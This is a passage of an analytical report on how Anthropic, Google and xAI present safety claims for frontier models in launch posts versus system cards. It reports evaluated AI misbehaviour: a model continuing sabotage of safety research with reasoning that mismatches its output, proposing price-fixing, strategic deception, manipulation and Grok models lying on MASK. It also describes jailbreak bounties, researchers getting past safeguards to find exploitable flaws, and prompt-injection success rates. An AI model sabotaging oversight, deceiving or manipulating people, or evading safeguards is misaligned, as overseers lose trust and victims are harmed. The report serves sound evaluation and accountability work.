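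In Fable 5's own private competition, testers made 2,000 submissions without a successful jailbreak. If those submissions took as long as the public attempts, they add up to about 20 hours, and the rule of three gives an upper limit of about one jailbreak every seven hours. The private testers may have worked much more slowly and carefully, which would lower that limit. The public results are also relevant to Fable 5 because both models had the same classifier. They differed in the probe, which uses a model's internal activity to select the conversations the classifier examines. Anthropic wrote in the card that this difference and the small number of attempts on Fable 5 limited its confidence, but it left both points out of the launch post.

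The assumption of a constant rate is also doubtful. Testers probably build a universal jailbreak out of partial successes, and if so, a thousand people trying for an hour each will achieve less than five people working for a month. Anthropic's figures don't include the number of participants, so readers can't tell which of these the bounty resembled.

It is also unclear whether the testers were as skilled and motivated as real attackers. They couldn't run highly automated attacks or go back to an earlier point in a conversation after a block. They were competing for a reward, but a criminal group might expect to earn far more from a working method. A tester who found one would also have to hand it in rather than keep or sell it.

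The UK AI Security Institute's experience suggests that testers' skill matters a lot. In the sentence after the bounty claim, Anthropic disclosed that the institute had "made progress towards" a universal jailbreak in a brief test, though it could have left this for the card, where few customers would have seen it. The card includes the institute's own account. Within a few hours, the institute's testers had a jailbreak that worked on single requests. After about two more days, it sometimes worked for several steps of a longer task, but they could not reliably get the model to complete long tasks.

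This doesn't contradict the bounty, because the institute had not found a universal jailbreak, but it makes the rule of three look like the wrong model. At a steady rate of 3 per 1,000 hours, a team would have only a 14% chance of finding one in 50 hours, and what it learned in that time would not improve its chances in the next 50. But the institute was already modifying its attack to work on longer tasks. It cautioned that its results were interim and that the time it took does not measure how robust Fable 5's safeguards are compared with other models'.

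The unnamed partner got no harmful answers to single requests, even with 30 publicly known jailbreaks, but the institute got such answers within a few hours using a method of its own. Both results can be true because a developer can prepare for methods that are already public, and the institute's was new. A serious attacker will also try to invent a new method.

Other testers, working mostly against the modified Opus 4.8, had mixed results. 10a Labs spent about 20 hours on a single task and made no progress. Trajectory Labs found no universal jailbreak, but it did find a method that completed one serious hacking task, and took five days to adapt it to the launch version of the safeguards. That is close to the "several days" that Anthropic expected, so the result supports Anthropic's own standard fairly well, at least for narrow jailbreaks.

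Anthropic chose tasks that its weaker models could usually complete, which strengthens the null result, because a tester who got nothing had most likely been stopped by the safeguards and not by the limits of the model. Anthropic also ran an automated attacker against several models. It got Fable 5 to complete 5% of a set of short tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 and 73% for Opus 4.7. This comparison is better evidence than the 1,000 hours because it used the same attacker each time, let the attacker return to earlier points in a conversation, and included Fable 5 itself. It also recorded some successful attacks, which shows that the test was hard enough to detect failures. The launch post includes a chart of the comparison, but the bounty result is easier to summarize in a sentence.

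### A level average with worse parts

Apart from the safeguards against misuse, Anthropic also claimed that the model's level of misaligned behaviour, such as deceiving users or cooperating with misuse, was low and similar to that of Opus 4.8.

The comparison comes from an automated audit. AI investigators put each model through about 2,900 sessions, based on about 1,450 scenarios, and tried to provoke bad behaviour. Another AI model, Mythos Preview, scored every session from 1 to 10 on several dozen scales. Anthropic compared the models' average scores on one of these scales, which covers misaligned behaviour of all kinds.

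"Similar" fits this method better than "low" because, as Anthropic warned in the card, the scores depend heavily on the choice of scenarios and are useful mainly for comparing models. The model's output, like Astra's, also often included remarks that it might be in a test. Anthropic found Mythos 5 slightly weaker than Mythos Preview, but mentioned only Opus 4.8 in the text of the launch post. Opus 4.8 was the natural comparison for most customers, who had never had access to Mythos Preview, but it also made the result look better.

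The card contains many narrower results, which are mixed. In the table below, lower is better except in the last two rows.

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continued sabotage of safety research that was already under way (UK AISI) | 1% | 2% | 14% |
| Partly refused to help with safety research (UK AISI) | 15.5% | 14.6% | 7.2% |
| Followed planted instructions while browsing, with the safeguards in use at launch | 0.5% | 2.0% | 6.5% |
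| Followed planted instructions while coding, with safeguards | 2.09% | 0.0% | 0.41% |
| Responded appropriately throughout long conversations about self-harm, without Anthropic's system prompt | 61% | 70% | 54% |
| The same, in the Claude app | 85% | Not available there | 96% (Fable 5) |

An average can stay level through all of this because improvements cancel deteriorations. Anthropic's audit included 86 scenarios built around good opportunities to undermine the company and its safety work, about 6% of the total. If the rate of bad behaviour in those scenarios rose from 1% to 14%, the overall rate would rise by less than 0.8 percentage points, and an improvement of about the same size in the other 94% would hide the increase. The average also gives every scenario the same weight, although sabotaged safety research could do far more damage than a flattering answer.

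The average from Anthropic's audit does not include the British institute's 14%, which came from the institute's own evaluation. It also excludes the work of Andon Labs, a company that has models run simulated vending-machine businesses. Andon Labs reported a partial regression from Opus 4.8. In a contest between Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices with its competitors, after describing this in its reasoning as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation".

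### What CAISS singled out

The Centre for AI Security and Safety (CAISS), at the Norwegian research institute Simula, compared the system card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with others from OpenAI and Google. It did not test the models. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* lists three areas in which the model had got worse: compromising safety research, prompt injection and self-harm. CAISS considered these the clearest sign that Anthropic had presented the model as better than the evidence showed. It said Anthropic had reported the regressions, but "quietly beneath a reassuring headline".

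Simula's summary describes Mythos 5 as about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research, based on a rate of 14% for Mythos 5 and 2% for Mythos Preview. The Mythos 5 rate is about fourteen times the 1% reported for Opus 4.8, which Anthropic chose as its baseline in the launch post. Both ratios are approximate because a reported 1% could be anything from 0.5% to 1.5%.

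The summary omits that the institute gave each model a record of earlier work in which the model appeared to have already started sabotaging the research, then measured how often it continued. In tests without such a record, Mythos 5 sabotaged nothing. A reader of the summary could easily conclude that Mythos 5 undermines one safety project in seven, which the card doesn't support.

Anthropic did not consider the 14% result "actively dangerous", because the testers had supplied the initial misbehaviour and earlier models had shown similar results in tests of this type. The institute nevertheless called the increase noteworthy, though it was unsure what it meant for real use. It pointed out that a model might slip into misbehaviour during ordinary work, for instance because a user's intentions become clear only later, and that a model inclined to continue would then keep going. When Mythos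 5 continued the misbehaviour from records that included reasoning, its own reasoning did not match its output in 69% of cases. For Mythos Preview the share was 68%, but of far fewer cases.

The self-harm regression mostly affects people who reach the model through other companies' products. Without the system prompt, the standing instructions Anthropic gives the model in its own app, Fable 5 responded appropriately in 58% of long conversations, compared with 61% for Opus 4.8. The margins of error were 10 points or more, so that difference could easily be due to chance. But Anthropic's reviewers also judged Fable 5 slightly weaker overall in these conversations, so the company was right to call it a regression. In the Claude app, updated instructions raised Fable 5's score to 96%, compared with 85% for Opus 4.8.

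On prompt injection, CAISS's criticism holds for browsing but not in every setting. Mythos 5 had the best result yet on an outside benchmark from Gray Swan, and it resisted attacks in coding better than Opus 4.8. In the browser, 6.5% of attacks succeeded with the safeguards in use at launch, thirteen times the rate for Opus 4.8. At least one attack worked in 25 of 129 scenarios, compared with 5 for Opus 4.8. Anthropic had developed new safeguards that stopped every attack in the test and planned to deploy them, but had not done so when it published the card. In the same chapter, it described the Mythos models as its most resilient yet against prompt injection.

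"Quietly" is a fair description of how Anthropic reported some of these results, but a harsh one for others. Anthropic mentioned the self-harm regression in the executive summary, on the card's first page of findings. The 14% figure is on page 130 of more than 300, though an earlier list of key findings includes the same weakness without the number. None of the three regressions appears in the launch post, whose only statement about the model's behaviour is the one about the average.

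CAISS found similar regressions in OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5 and considered the pattern common to the leading developers. It also judged that Anthropic gave more information than OpenAI or Google about how its models compared with competitors'. Analysts who rely on these documents can only criticise what a company has published, so a developer that had omitted the institute's findings would have looked better in this part of the review.

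CAISS also objected to a safeguard that lowered the model's performance on some advanced tasks without notifying users. In the launch post, Anthropic listed classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities, and promised to inform users whenever one sent a request to Opus 4.8. The card describes a fourth kind, for work on building frontier AI models. On June 11, two days after the launch, Anthropic changed that safeguard to send requests to an Opus model as well, and revised the card to match.

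### The suspension

On June 12, three days after the launch, the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had got past Fable 5's safeguards and had the model identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a vulnerability.

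The bounty claim about universal jailbreaks was still true because Amazon's method was narrow. Anthropic also found in testing that several less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. But the claim did not cover narrow jailbreaks, and a narrow one was enough to take the product off the market for nearly three weeks.

On the day of the suspension, Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that it, the US government, UK AISI and private organisations had red-teamed the safeguards "for thousands of hours in total". This is compatible with the launch post, since the 1,000 hours came from the bounty alone. The rule of three doesn't suit the larger number, because the total mixes very different kinds of testing, including automated and expert attacks, and the statement doesn't break it down. Anthropic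 also repeated that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, but this time it named UK AISI among the testers without mentioning the institute's progress towards one.

The government lifted its controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier. According to Anthropic, the classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also interrupts more harmless coding work. The company did not say how many attempts the 99% figure was based on. It also reported that CAISI, the American testing body, had examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. CAISI is a named third party, but the description of its view comes from Anthropic.

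In the same announcement, Anthropic proposed a way of grading jailbreaks, which it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft grades jailbreaks on how far they take the user beyond existing tools, how many different offensive tasks they work for, how little effort an attack then takes, and how easily others could obtain the technique. The word "universal" describes only the number of tasks. Anthropic expects most narrow jailbreaks to be of low to moderate severity, but by its criteria, one that gave a large advantage and was easy to use could be serious. Readers would learn considerably more from a future launch post that reported the worst jailbreak found on each of the four criteria than from a count of hours in which nobody found a universal one.

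### From "very low" to "low"

The card also contains a conclusion claim about alignment risk, the risk that misaligned actions by the model lead to serious harm. Anthropic originally called this risk "low" in the executive summary, but corrected it to "very low" on June 25 to match the full assessment later in the card. A month later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 still described Fable 5's alignment risk as very low.

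In the model card for Fable 5.1, the next version, Anthropic changed its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm to "low rather than very low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures of incidents involving models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations.

Anthropic attached no probability to either term in these summaries, so outsiders can't tell how much its risk estimate changed. It helps that Anthropic put the old and new ratings in the same sentence, because "low" would sound reassuring to anyone who didn't know the previous one. The "low" in Fable 5's launch post instead described the amount of misaligned behaviour in the audit. Incidents elsewhere could show that such tests miss something, which would give Anthropic good reason to raise its risk estimate even if a model's audit score hadn't changed.

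## Google's Gemini models: from "most comprehensive" testing to published thresholds

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a safety report. A spokesperson said that the company had tested the model, and for about three weeks outsiders had little other information about the testing. Google published the first model card in mid-April, and critics complained that it was late and had too little detail.

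The spokesperson's statement was a process claim, and it would have been true whatever the tests had found. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report*, published in November 2025, noted that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached an "alert threshold" for cyberattacks, an early warning that a model may be approaching a dangerous level of ability. Google looked further and concluded that the model had not reached that level.

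In the May 9 version of its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), Google promised a detailed technical report once the 2.5 series was "generally available". The report was out by August 1, when Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) referred readers to it. Preview status may matter to a business that needs stable software, but it matters much less for safety because someone who wants help with an attack can use a preview.

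### A superlative about effort

Google launched Gemini 3 Pro on November 18, 2025, also as a preview, but this time it published a safety report in the same month. *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* (Hassabis, Kavukcuoglu and Pichai, 2025), the launch post, gives 13 capability benchmark scores for the model and its Deep Think mode, most to a tenth of a percentage point. The safety section has two paragraphs and no numerical results. In it, Google claims that it put Gemini 3 through its "most comprehensive set of safety evaluations" for any AI model so far.

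The phrase "most comprehensive" is less informative than it seems. It compares Gemini 3 only with Google's earlier models, so its meaning depends on how thoroughly Google tested those. It also leaves unclear whether "comprehensive" refers to the number of tests, the range of risks or the hours of work. A company could make the same claim about each new model by keeping its old tests and adding one.

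A model can be tested more comprehensively than its predecessor and still do worse. If a developer runs 100 tests on one model and finds 5 problems, then runs 200 on the next and finds 40, the second model has had the more comprehensive evaluation even though it showed more problems. A larger set of tests is also not always better. Google retired several cybersecurity tests from its earlier model cards because they added little to its main benchmark, which was sensible even though it reduced the number of tests.

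The launch post also contains outcome claims, and the framework report is one place to look for the numbers behind them.

| Statement in the launch post | Type of claim | What the framework report adds |
|---|---|---|
| "Most comprehensive set of safety evaluations" | Process | Tests in five areas of risk, but no comparison with the amount of earlier testing |
| "Our most secure model yet" | Conclusion | A list of security measures, but no overall comparison |
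| Reduced sycophancy | Outcome without a figure | Nothing |
| More resistance to prompt injection | Outcome without a figure | A list of defences, but no success rate for attacks |
| Better protection against misuse for cyberattacks | Outcome without a figure | Scores for the model's hacking ability, but not for the protection |
| Assessments by outside experts | Process | Summaries of findings, without the testers' names |

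The framework report contains no figures for any of the three specific outcome claims. It has none for sycophancy because Google's framework covers only severe risks. The launch post refers readers to Gemini 3's model card for more information.

The report describes classifiers, removal of suspicious links and requests for user confirmation as defenses against prompt injection. These are all process claims. But OpenAI and Anthropic published the share of such attacks that succeeded against Astra and Mythos 5, including Anthropic's unflattering result for browsing.

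The result closest to sycophancy is less favourable to Gemini 3 Pro than the launch post is. Google had a chatbot play a user with a decision to make, and measured how often Gemini used manipulative techniques on it. Gemini 3 Pro used them more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, both when instructed to persuade and when only supposed to help. The report doesn't give the rates.

Google saw no evidence that these techniques worked any better. In a study with 610 people, both models changed beliefs and behaviour more than flashcards did on most measures, but the difference between the two models was not statistically significant. Customers who had read that Gemini 3 tells them "what you need to hear, not just what you want to hear" would probably have wanted to know about the manipulation results, even though manipulation differs from flattery and a model could improve on one while getting worse on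 the other.

### The cyber and biology results

The framework report is much stronger on dangerous abilities. Google calls its capability thresholds Critical Capability Levels. A model reaches the cybersecurity level if it gives attackers enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". Google concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached this or any other critical level and was therefore acceptable to release.

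The main cyber test consists of challenges at the level of an experienced professional, such as writing code to exploit a known vulnerability. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard ones, compared with 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models. Google gave the model 75 attempts at each challenge and counted it as solved if any attempt worked, so a model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts has about an even chance of getting credit. This scoring suits a test of danger, because a real attacker can also keep trying. Google also counted two challenges that the model solved through an unintended shortcut, because its experts thought the model could probably have solved them properly.

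The jump from 6 to 11 is hard to interpret because Google gave the new model extra tools, including web search. Google cautioned that this ruled out a strict comparison with older models.

Gemini 3 Pro scored 11 out of 12, which put it over the alert threshold. Google then relied on a second, harder set of 13 challenges, each simulating a complete attack with several stages. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of them, and Google took these preliminary results as confirmation that the model was below the critical level.

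A score of zero can rule out a dangerous level of ability only if a model at that level would probably have scored higher. If such a model would solve one in five of these challenges on average, it would have about a 5% chance of failing all 13, so a zero would be strong evidence that the tested model is below that level. If it would solve one in twenty, the chance of a zero would be about 51%, and the evidence would be very weak. The report doesn't specify how many of the 13 a model at the critical level should solve. Google's experts reviewed the results and made a judgement.

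The harder test also differs slightly from the threshold, because it measures whether the model can carry out an attack alone, whereas the threshold concerns how much the model helps an attacker. A criminal who gets stuck at the second of four stages might need the model only for that stage. Google partly addresses this by using the skills in the first test to estimate how much a model would reduce an attacker's costs, but Gemini 3 Pro did very well on that test.

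The biology results are harder to summarize in one score. Gemini 3 Pro did significantly better than Gemini 2.5 Deep Think on LAB-Bench, a set of multiple-choice questions about laboratory work, but not on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments. When experts tried to get the model to help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, they found that it mostly saved time compared with searching the web. Its answers usually lacked the detail that an attacker with few resources would need.

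Google also considered a randomised trial by Panoplia Laboratories, in which novices attempted laboratory tasks with either AI models or only the internet. This comes close to measuring the relevant outcome because it tests what people can do rather than a model's knowledge. However, the results were preliminary, the Gemini model in the trial was the older 2.5 Pro, and the framework report gives no figures from it.

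### Outside findings without names

The launch post names the UK AI Security Institute among the bodies that had early access, and Apollo, Vaultis and Dreadnode among the companies that made independent assessments. The framework report calls all the testers "third party evaluator(s)". Readers therefore can't match the findings in the report to the testers named in the post.

| Area | What the outside testers found, according to Google |
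|---|---|
| Chemical and biological | Some time saved for trained users; little or even negative value for others |
| Radiological and nuclear | "Moderate" potential for misuse, the second-lowest of four grades |
| Cybersecurity | Faster than people at some well-defined tasks; weaker on hard tasks |
| Extremism and harm to democracy | A "low" rate of overtly harmful answers to about 75,000 prompts |
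| Sabotage of AI research | More able than earlier Gemini models, but inconsistent at complex sabotage |
| Deception | "A substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances" |

These findings are more informative than the names. But Google wrote the summaries, and the testers had worked on a similar earlier version of the model. The count of 75,000 prompts is hard to interpret without a rate, because "low" could mean 75 harmful answers (0.1%) or 1,500 (2%). Google judged that the outside results as a whole were consistent with its own and confirmed that its approach was effective.

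Google should have included its finding on deception in the launch post. It acknowledged that deceptive behaviour could affect users in rare situations, but argued that it was very unlikely to cause severe harm because Gemini 3 Pro wasn't good enough at avoiding detection or understanding its own circumstances. The model had solved one of four tests of stealth and three of eleven tests of situational awareness.

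That argument is reasonable for a model with those scores, but it will stop holding as models improve. It also assumes that Gemini did not deliberately underperform. Google checked for this and didn't find any, though it did find transcripts in which the model clearly recognised that it was in an artificial environment.

### What "cannot rule out" means

Unlike most conclusion claims, "cannot rule out" describes the evidence rather than the model. Google gives a model this label if it can't show that the model is below a critical level, after allowing a safety margin for the limits of its tests. Google then applies safeguards as a precaution. OpenAI followed similar reasoning when it treated GPT-5 as High capability in biology without definitive evidence.

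The label has an advantage over "we found no evidence of danger", which a developer can say after very little testing. If a developer has to rule a danger out, weak testing counts against the release because it leaves the question open, so the developer has a reason to test properly. But the label also covers a very wide range of probabilities. A company that sees a 5% chance that its model is past the threshold and a company that sees a 60% chance could both say that they can't rule it out, and a reader would want very different safeguards from each.

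The label can also be temporary. Google at first could not rule out that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the critical level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. After further analysis, it concluded that the model had not. The Gemini 3 report mentions this change but doesn't describe the analysis, so readers can't tell from the report why Google changed its assessment.

Thresholds can also change. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the alert threshold in this area in August, but Gemini 3 Pro did not in November, even though it scored higher on some of the biology questions. Google had revised its framework in between and considered the new version better calibrated to real-world harm. The revision may well be an improvement, since a multiple-choice score is a poor guide to what an attacker could do. But "alert threshold not reached" therefore doesn't imply that the newer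 model had less knowledge in this area than the older one.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and Gemini 3 Pro all reached the alert threshold for cybersecurity. So did the next version, Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to an excerpt from its model card on ConductAtlas, a website that annotates AI companies' documents. Google reported that this model's cyber abilities had increased again but were still below the critical level. Because every one of these models reached the alert threshold, the alert doesn't show how much closer each one has come to the critical level.

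Google revised its rules again in April 2026, when its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) introduced "Tracked Capability Levels" for risks that are significant but not severe. One of them covers models with enough stealth and situational awareness that, without further safeguards, Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". The Gemini 3 report had used almost the same definition for a critical level. Models that reach a critical level need a safety case (a structured argument that the risk is acceptable), but models that reach only a tracked level do not.

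The earlier version was weaker than its name suggested, so this change is less of a demotion than it looks. Google had called that version exploratory and had set no explicit criteria for accepting the risk. Under the new rules, a model that reaches the tracked level needs a risk assessment, and Google may accept the risk if its safeguards are adequate or if the model is very unlikely to have the necessary harmful tendencies. The second condition would be hard to argue for a model as prone to deception as outside testers found Gemini 3 Pro to be in some settings.

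The framework also allows Google to consider what other companies have released. If a rival's model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards, Google may conclude that its own release adds little risk. That is often true for a single release, but if every developer reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for all of them. A reader who sees the word "acceptable" also can't tell how much that judgment depends on what a competitor has released.

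### Deep Think: safe to launch, without a result

In November 2025, Hassabis and colleagues held back Gemini 3's Deep Think mode, which spends longer reasoning about a problem, to allow "extra time for safety evaluations". When Google updated the mode in February 2026, it said that additional evaluations had confirmed the model was safe to launch.

This statement also joins a process claim to a conclusion without reporting an outcome, and "confirmed" suggests that Google already believed the model was safe and that the tests supported that belief. Without a published result, readers can't tell which dangers the evaluations covered, whether the model set off any alerts, or what result would have stopped the launch. Delaying a release for more testing is still a good sign, because the company gives something up by waiting, but it is better evidence that Google took the tests seriously than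 that the model passed them comfortably.

There is a case for not writing a new report on every update, since a company that updates its products every few weeks would produce many nearly identical reports. Google presents Deep Think as a mode of Gemini 3, not a separate model. Under the rules described in the Gemini 3 report, a later version needs a further risk assessment only if it has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better.

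That reasoning fits Deep Think badly. In the November launch post, Google called the mode a "step-change" in reasoning. Its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, had its own model card, and Google at first couldn't rule out that it had reached a critical level in biology. If longer reasoning could bring one Gemini model that close to that level, readers had good reason to want the results for the next. Even a short table of scores and alert thresholds for each area would have given critics something to examine beyond the word "confirmed".

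### Gemini 4 Argon: the announcement and the report

*Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced Google's next leading model on September 30, 2026, as "rolling out soon". The first users were a select group of cyber defenders in Google's Fairwind Program (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*). They received the model without its cyber guardrails, while developers, businesses and consumers had to wait (Zorz, 2026, *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws*).

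Google published its safety material on October 13, in a short form and a long one. The short form is a blog post, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), which Google introduces as an account of its "approach to safety and security". An approach is a process, and "safely" in the title describes how Google developed the model, though a customer could easily think it also describes how the model behaves.

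Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) runs to more than 90 pages, compared with 25 for the Gemini 3 framework report, and is better organised. For cyberattacks, manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, Google explains how the harm could happen, assesses the model against the critical level, covers outside testing and then draws a conclusion. This structure helps readers who doubt a conclusion find the argument for it.

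Several parts address gaps in the earlier Gemini 3 report, which only described the safeguards against misuse and stated that red teams continually tested them. Google now has a chapter on how well those safeguards work, including how it grades the severity of jailbreaks, with separate sections for cybersecurity and for chemical and biological harm. In the chapter on losing control of AI systems, Google spends about three pages on the key assumptions behind its assessment. Critics of a conclusion claim most need to know its assumptions, because a developer can measure everything correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion by assuming, for instance, that a monitor would notice misbehaviour.

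The sections on outside testing take up about a page in each of the three areas of misuse, while Google's own assessments against the critical levels take up about five pages for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, two for cybersecurity and eleven for manipulation. A page is enough to identify a tester, describe the method and give the main result, but readers would still need a report from the testers themselves to check the work.

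Google states in one heading that "There is no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D," and in the next that some parts of the work are becoming automated while humans remain involved. For Gemini 3, Google had relied on RE-Bench, a public set of research tasks that outsiders can also run. The 2026 framework also allows the company to use information about its own progress. This is arguably more relevant than a benchmark score, since the danger is that AI speeds up real research. But it is harder to check, because only Google can see how fast its own research is going.

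### What the wait costs

Google improved its reporting considerably from 2025 to 2026. In 2025, the public could use Gemini 2.5 Pro for about three weeks before Google published any report. In 2026, Google published a much fuller report 13 days after announcing Argon. It had at first restricted access to vetted users, so the delay could do less harm.

It could still do harm, however, because an AI model without cyber guardrails could affect anyone whose software it is used to attack, including people outside the Fairwind Program. Google's framework allows it to skip the full capability assessment for low-risk releases to a small number of trusted testers if its internal reviewers accept the remaining risk. Vetting users makes misuse less likely, but it doesn't protect against a stolen account or a model that does something nobody asked for. For 13 days, outsiders who wanted to judge that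 decision could read the announcement but not the assessment.

The wait also shapes first impressions, because journalists write about a model on the day of the announcement, when the developer's own claims are the main material. Kovacs reported Google's claim that Argon had found a critical vulnerability in software used by hospitals worldwide. This is good news if the hospitals can fix it, but it is also a sign of the ability that Google's cyber threshold is meant to track. Readers could learn about the achievement on October 1, but Google's account of the risk did not appear until October 13, when many would have stopped following the story.

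Each day of delay in publishing a safety report matters more when new models are released quickly. On October 28, *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) introduced another model as Google's strongest, with "state-of-the-art cybersecurity". By then, Argon had been Google's newest flagship for 28 days, and its safety report had been public for 15 of them.

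## xAI's Grok models: a numerical pass mark

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card. *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025) reported that the company claimed to have run internal evaluations but gave no details. Dan Hendrycks, a director of the Center for AI Safety who advises xAI, wrote that it had tested the model on "dangerous capability evals" but didn't give the results. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, xAI had committed to being transparent about its risk assessments and their outcomes.

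Outsiders could conclude only that xAI had probably run some tests. As with Google's early statement about Gemini 2.5 Pro, the claim would have been true whatever the test results were. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at xAI's competitor Anthropic, wondered which evaluations xAI had run, whether it had run them properly and whether the results warranted more safeguards. Any careful customer would have asked the same questions, even without a competing interest.

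A missing report doesn't prove that the results were bad, but one of the results here was important. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), dated August 20, more than a month after the launch, calls the model's biology abilities the area of highest concern. Grok 4 scored 60% on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, compared with 22.1% for human experts. By the card's date, xAI had installed filters to block help with biological and chemical weapons. The card doesn't say when the tests were run or the filters installed, so readers can't tell what xAI knew in July. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on LessWrong, states that Grok 4 had no meaningful guardrails at launch.

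Grok 4 fell outside the only safety rules xAI had published. Those rules, a draft framework from February 2025, covered only future models "not currently in development" (xAI, 2025), and xAI later disclosed that it had begun training Grok 4 in about September 2024.

Users could still test the product, and they soon noticed that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering political questions. xAI acknowledged this and changed the model's instructions. But this kind of checking works best for behaviour that ordinary users are likely to see, and few of them can judge advice on virology.

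### The rule and the test

On the same date as Grok 4's card, xAI (2025) published a full framework with an unusually clear condition for deploying a model: "maintaining a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK". A reader can check this by comparing one number with 50%. OpenAI and Google relied more on their own judgement for Astra and Gemini 3 Pro.

MASK is a public set of 1,000 questions that measures whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. For each question, the tester does three things:

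1. Put the model in a situation where a lie would be useful, and record its answer.
2. Ask in a separate conversation, without the pressure, what the model believes.
3. Compare the two, and count a lie if the model has a consistent belief and its first answer explicitly contradicts it.

In one example from the LessWrong post, the model plays a marketing assistant at the San Diego Zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. If the model tells the tourist that the zoo has them, but says in the neutral conversation that it doesn't, the tester counts that as a lie.

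The dishonesty rate is the share of all questions on which the model lies, so refusals, evasions and questions on which the model has no consistent belief count as not lying. According to the same post, Grok 2 lied on 63% of the questions, was honest on 14% and did something else on 23%. It would have failed xAI's rule, but a model could pass by lying on 49% of the questions, telling the truth on 1% and refusing or evading the other half.

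### The published results

xAI's own cards contain all the scores in this table.

| Model | Date of card | Test conditions | Dishonesty rate | Below 50%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | August 20, 2025 | MASK, with an instruction to be honest | 43% | Yes |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | August 26, 2025 | MASK | 71.9% | No |
| Grok 4 Fast, with reasoning | September 19, 2025 | MASK, without an instruction to be honest | 47% | Yes |
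| Grok 4 Fast, without reasoning | September 19, 2025 | The same | 63% | No |
| Grok 4.1 Thinking | November 17, 2025 | MASK, with the prompt used in the product | 49% | Yes |
| Grok 4.1 Non-Thinking | November 17, 2025 | The same | 46% | Yes |
| Grok 4.20, single agent | April 7, 2026 | A modified MASK | 27% | Yes, on a changed test |
| Grok 4.20, multi-agent | April 7, 2026 | None | Not reported | Unknown |
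| Grok 4.5 | July 14, 2026 | MASK-Rectified | 0.67% | xAI had dropped the rule |
| Grok 4.6 | August 12, 2026 | MASK-Rectified | 1.90% | xAI had dropped the rule |

Six days after publishing the rule, xAI published a result that broke it. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) reports the MASK result of 71.9% without mentioning the limit. xAI explained that it had built the model for coding and did not expect people to use it widely as a general assistant, so the MASK results "do not currently pose serious concerns". In its launch post, xAI said it had quietly released the model a week earlier under the codename "sonic", so some people were probably using it around the time xAI published the rule.

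The explanation is partly reasonable, since few programmers will ask a coding tool to sell tickets to see a mammoth. But xAI acknowledged in the same card that people could use the model for general chat, and gave this as its reason for running MASK. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher also argues that the risk of losing control may be greater with a coding agent, because it takes actions as well as answering questions. Gallagher, who writes about the Midas Project's work tracking whether AI companies keep their safety promises, accuses xAI of ignoring its own rule.

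xAI had a possible defence that neither Gallagher nor the LessWrong post considers. The last part of the framework allows that, for some types of release, the expected benefits may outweigh the risks that a benchmark has identified. xAI's example was a model with dangerous cyber abilities that it gives only to trusted defenders. A coding model on general sale is a different case, and in the card xAI neither cited this exception nor weighed any benefits against the dishonesty. An exception this broad also weakens the rule, because a company could use it for almost any model.

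Grok 4 Fast was harder to exempt because xAI did not present it as a specialist tool. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) gives a rate of 63% when the model answers without reasoning first, and again does not mention the rule. xAI usefully advised developers who particularly needed truthful answers to keep reasoning on and tell the model to be honest, but it deployed both modes even though the framework made 50% a condition for deployment.

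Grok 4.1 narrowly passed. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) confirms that the rate of lying was 49% for the Thinking version and 43% for Grok 4. Gallagher mistakenly calls the 49% an "honesty rate". The card also says that training Grok 4.1 to be honest "drops the rate" at which it lies. This may well be true compared with a version that didn't get the training, but xAI gave no figure for one, and the finished model lied more often than Grok 4.

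The Decoder's *Grok 4.1 tops emotional intelligence scores yet drifts into sycophancy* describes a launch in which xAI promoted the model's empathy and reported that users preferred it to the previous version in 64.78% of comparisons. But according to the card, the sycophancy rate rose from 7% for Grok 4 to 19% for the Thinking version of Grok 4.1 and 23% for the non-thinking version. The Decoder suggests that the push for emotional intelligence made the model more eager to please. That's plausible, but the card includes no test of it.

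### What a precise number makes possible

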